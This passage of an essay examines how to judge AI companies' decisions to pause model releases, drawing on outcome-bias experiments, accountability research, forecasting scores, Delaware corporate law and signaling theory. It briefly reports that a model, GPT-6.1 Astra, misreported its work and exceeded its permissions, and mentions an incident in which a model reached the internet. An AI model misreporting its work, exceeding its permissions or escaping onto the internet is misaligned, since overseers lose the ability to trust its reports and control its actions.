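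Outcome bias can also lead people to trust the wrong person. In the last experiment, 111 students said whether they would let a classmate choose between two decks of cards for them, with a red card winning $20. Some learned that the classmate had drawn a losing black card from a deck of unknown composition, sensibly switched to an ordinary deck, and lost again. Twelve became less willing to let the classmate choose, and three became more willing. In another case, the classmate drew a winning red card from the unknown deck, switched to the ordinary deck even though that made less sense, and won again. Thirteen students then became more willing to let the classmate choose, and one became less willing.

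Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings of the decision differed between success and failure by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a larger gap than in the original study. The gap was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. If outsiders don't know what an executive knew, a disaster is some evidence that the executive ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey accept this, which is why they told participants everything the decision-maker knew. A company that publishes what it knew when it paused gives outsiders less reason to judge it by what happened next.

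### Should decision-makers answer for the method or the result?

People can be held accountable for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they made it (process accountability). Process accountability seems fairer for a pause, whose result may never be known, but the research gives it only qualified support.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on how people think when they expect to have to justify themselves. Accountability can improve their judgement, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't help. Accountability works best when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they aren't defending something they have already said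 or done.

A chief executive who explains a pause to shareholders usually meets few of these conditions. The decision is already made, and the executive knows that shareholders want growth. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability can lead managers to stress what their key audiences will accept over what is accurate. A reviewer who questions the executive before the decision, without revealing an opinion, should do more good.

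The largest direct comparison of the two forms of accountability comes from a forecasting tournament. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people to answer for their accuracy, their method or both. Over ten months, the forecasters put probabilities on up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Those who answered only for their method were scored on how actively they researched and updated their forecasts and how useful other forecasters found their reasoning.

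The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. The combined forecasts scored 0.28 for the outcome group, 0.30 for the group judged on both, and 0.33 for the process group. But readers learned more from the process group's explanations. An organisation that wants to use what it learned from one decision in the next has reason to value such explanations.

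Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments and found that neither kind of accountability was better overall. Outcome accountability did better in complex tasks and process accountability in simple ones, though results varied widely within both groups. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) likewise found an advantage for process accountability in simple judgements but not in more complex ones.

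An executive who pauses a model may never find out whether the decision was right, whereas the tournament's forecasters kept learning whether they had been. That makes outcome accountability hard to apply, even though the complexity of the decision seems to favour it. A company can get some of the benefit by asking the people who decide for forecasts that can later be checked, such as whether engineers will finish a safeguard by January or whether a longer test will confirm the first result. If someone gives the safeguard an 80% chance of being ready on time and it is, the Brier score is 0.08. If it is late, the score is 1.28. After 30 or 40 such forecasts, the company would know whose confidence to trust, even if it never learned whether any pause had prevented a disaster.

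### What courts ask of directors

US courts already review directors' decisions this way under the business judgement rule. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder overcomes that presumption, the decision stands if it had any rational business purpose. The rule exists because judges know less about business than directors do, and because directors who had to pay for every bad result would avoid risks worth taking.

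*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows that a good result doesn't excuse a careless process. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute presentation, without seeing a written study of the company's value. The price was $55 a share, when the market price was about $38. Delaware's Supreme Court still found the directors grossly negligent, because they hadn't informed themselves. The state legislature soon let companies shield directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness.

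The rule does not protect directors who act in bad faith or have a conflict of interest. Owning shares isn't usually a conflict, because it gives directors the same interest as other shareholders. That makes sense when only shareholders' money is at risk, but shareholders' shared interest in launching a dangerous model may endanger everyone else.

Courts also developed the rule mainly for directors, and it is less clear how far it protects officers, such as the chief executives who decide on releases. The rule protects a careful decision to release a model as much as a careful decision to pause. A reviewer of an AI pause could ask, as the court did, what the deciders read, how long they took and whom they consulted. But avoiding gross negligence is too low a standard for a decision that might affect thousands of lives, so the reviewer should also test the reasoning.

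### A record made at the time

Such a review needs a record from before anyone knew the outcome. *Reflections* recommends that officials publicly list their assumptions and answer a question Alexander had asked Sencer, which was what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead. It also recommends stating probabilities, less for precision than because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. The flu experts disliked giving numbers and thought it unprofessional. When experts refuse, *Reflections* recommends asking them Alexander's question instead.

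The table applies these ideas to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September 2026.

| A record should state | What OpenAI made public |
|---|---|
| The evidence, including weaknesses in the tests | Two faults described in words: the model misreported its work and exceeded its permissions. No scores |
| The probability of serious harm, from each adviser | None |
| Dissent, with the dissenters' reasons | None |
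| The cost that the company accepted | None |
| What would allow the release to go ahead | The model needs "more time to meet our safety standards"; no specific test |
| The date of the next review | None |

OpenAI may have all of this in its internal files, and it has good reasons to keep some of it private, but outsiders can't tell from the public account whether the decision was close. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from researchers, most of whom welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted a way to find out how the company had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

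A complete entry could fit on one page. To use invented figures, it might record a 3% estimated chance of serious harm, one adviser's estimate of 0.2% and the reasons for it, an accepted loss of $400 million, and a review date of 15 January. It might also require the model to stay within its permissions in 9,990 of 10,000 test tasks. If the model then passed and OpenAI released it, people could ask whether 3% was a reasonable estimate in September and whether that risk justified the loss, rather than argue about whether the pause was wise in general.

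### Is an announced pause just publicity?

Some observers doubt that these pauses have much to do with safety. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". Announcing a pause can make a company look responsible and its product look powerful. A call for everyone to pause could also hold back rivals who are catching up.

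Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points to a shortage of computing power as a more practical reason to slow down. In September, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with its rivals. The same week, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had left it short of capacity. A company in that position might want to move chips from training to serving customers and describe the move as caution.

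The dates don't support this explanation for OpenAI's August pause, which began before customers had Astra. The September pause came after the shortage, so it could have freed some capacity, but it also followed a documented incident in which a model reached the internet. A pause can have both a real safety reason and a commercial benefit.

The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) offers a way to tell sincere pauses from empty ones. Spence argued that a signal is informative only if sending it isn't worthwhile for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. Suppose a pause brings publicity worth $100 million, and a company that cares about safety values the reduced risk at another $1 billion. If the pause costs $50 million, a careless company would also gain from announcing one, so the announcement doesn't distinguish the two. If it costs $500 million, only the careful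 company gains.

A pause is more convincing if it delays something that was ready to earn money and if outsiders can verify the original date and the delay. It is also more convincing if the company acts before an incident or a regulator forces it to, and doesn't make its pause depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic's pretraining delay meets the last two conditions, but outsiders can't verify its original date.

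A sceptic can answer that outsiders rarely know what a pause costs a company or how it benefits. A company loses nothing by "pausing" a model that was already late. Even an expensive pause may pay off if it attracts recruits, reassures investors or persuades lawmakers to write rules that suit the company. For a company of Anthropic's size, the publicity might be worth far more than $100 million.

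That answer is hard to refute, but it matters more for predicting the next pause than for judging this one. Holding back a dangerous model protects people whatever the motive. But a company that pauses for publicity will be less willing to pause when nobody is watching or when the news would embarrass it. Regular records of small, unannounced pauses would therefore be better evidence of sincerity than a long essay about a famous pause.

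### When the record becomes paperwork

Records can also become a way to avoid blame. Chang and colleagues note that people held accountable for their method tend to follow standard practice, because they can then say they did what was expected if things go wrong. An executive could collect five cautious memos, list a token objection and release the model as planned. That file would look better than Kelsey's, which was mostly letters asking for more data.

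Lawsuits may make this worse, because staff who expect a court to read their estimates may write vaguer ones. A company could help keep estimates candid by judging reviewers on their accuracy over many decisions and never punishing them for a single wrong estimate.

Someone also has to read the records. Once a year, a company could give outside reviewers a sample of them, including both pauses and releases, with the decision and everything that happened afterwards removed. The reviewers would write down what they would have done and then compare answers. The exercise would work best on smaller cases, because reviewers would recognise the famous ones. If they often couldn't tell from the file why anyone would have chosen to pause or release, the company would know that its staff were treating the records as a formality.
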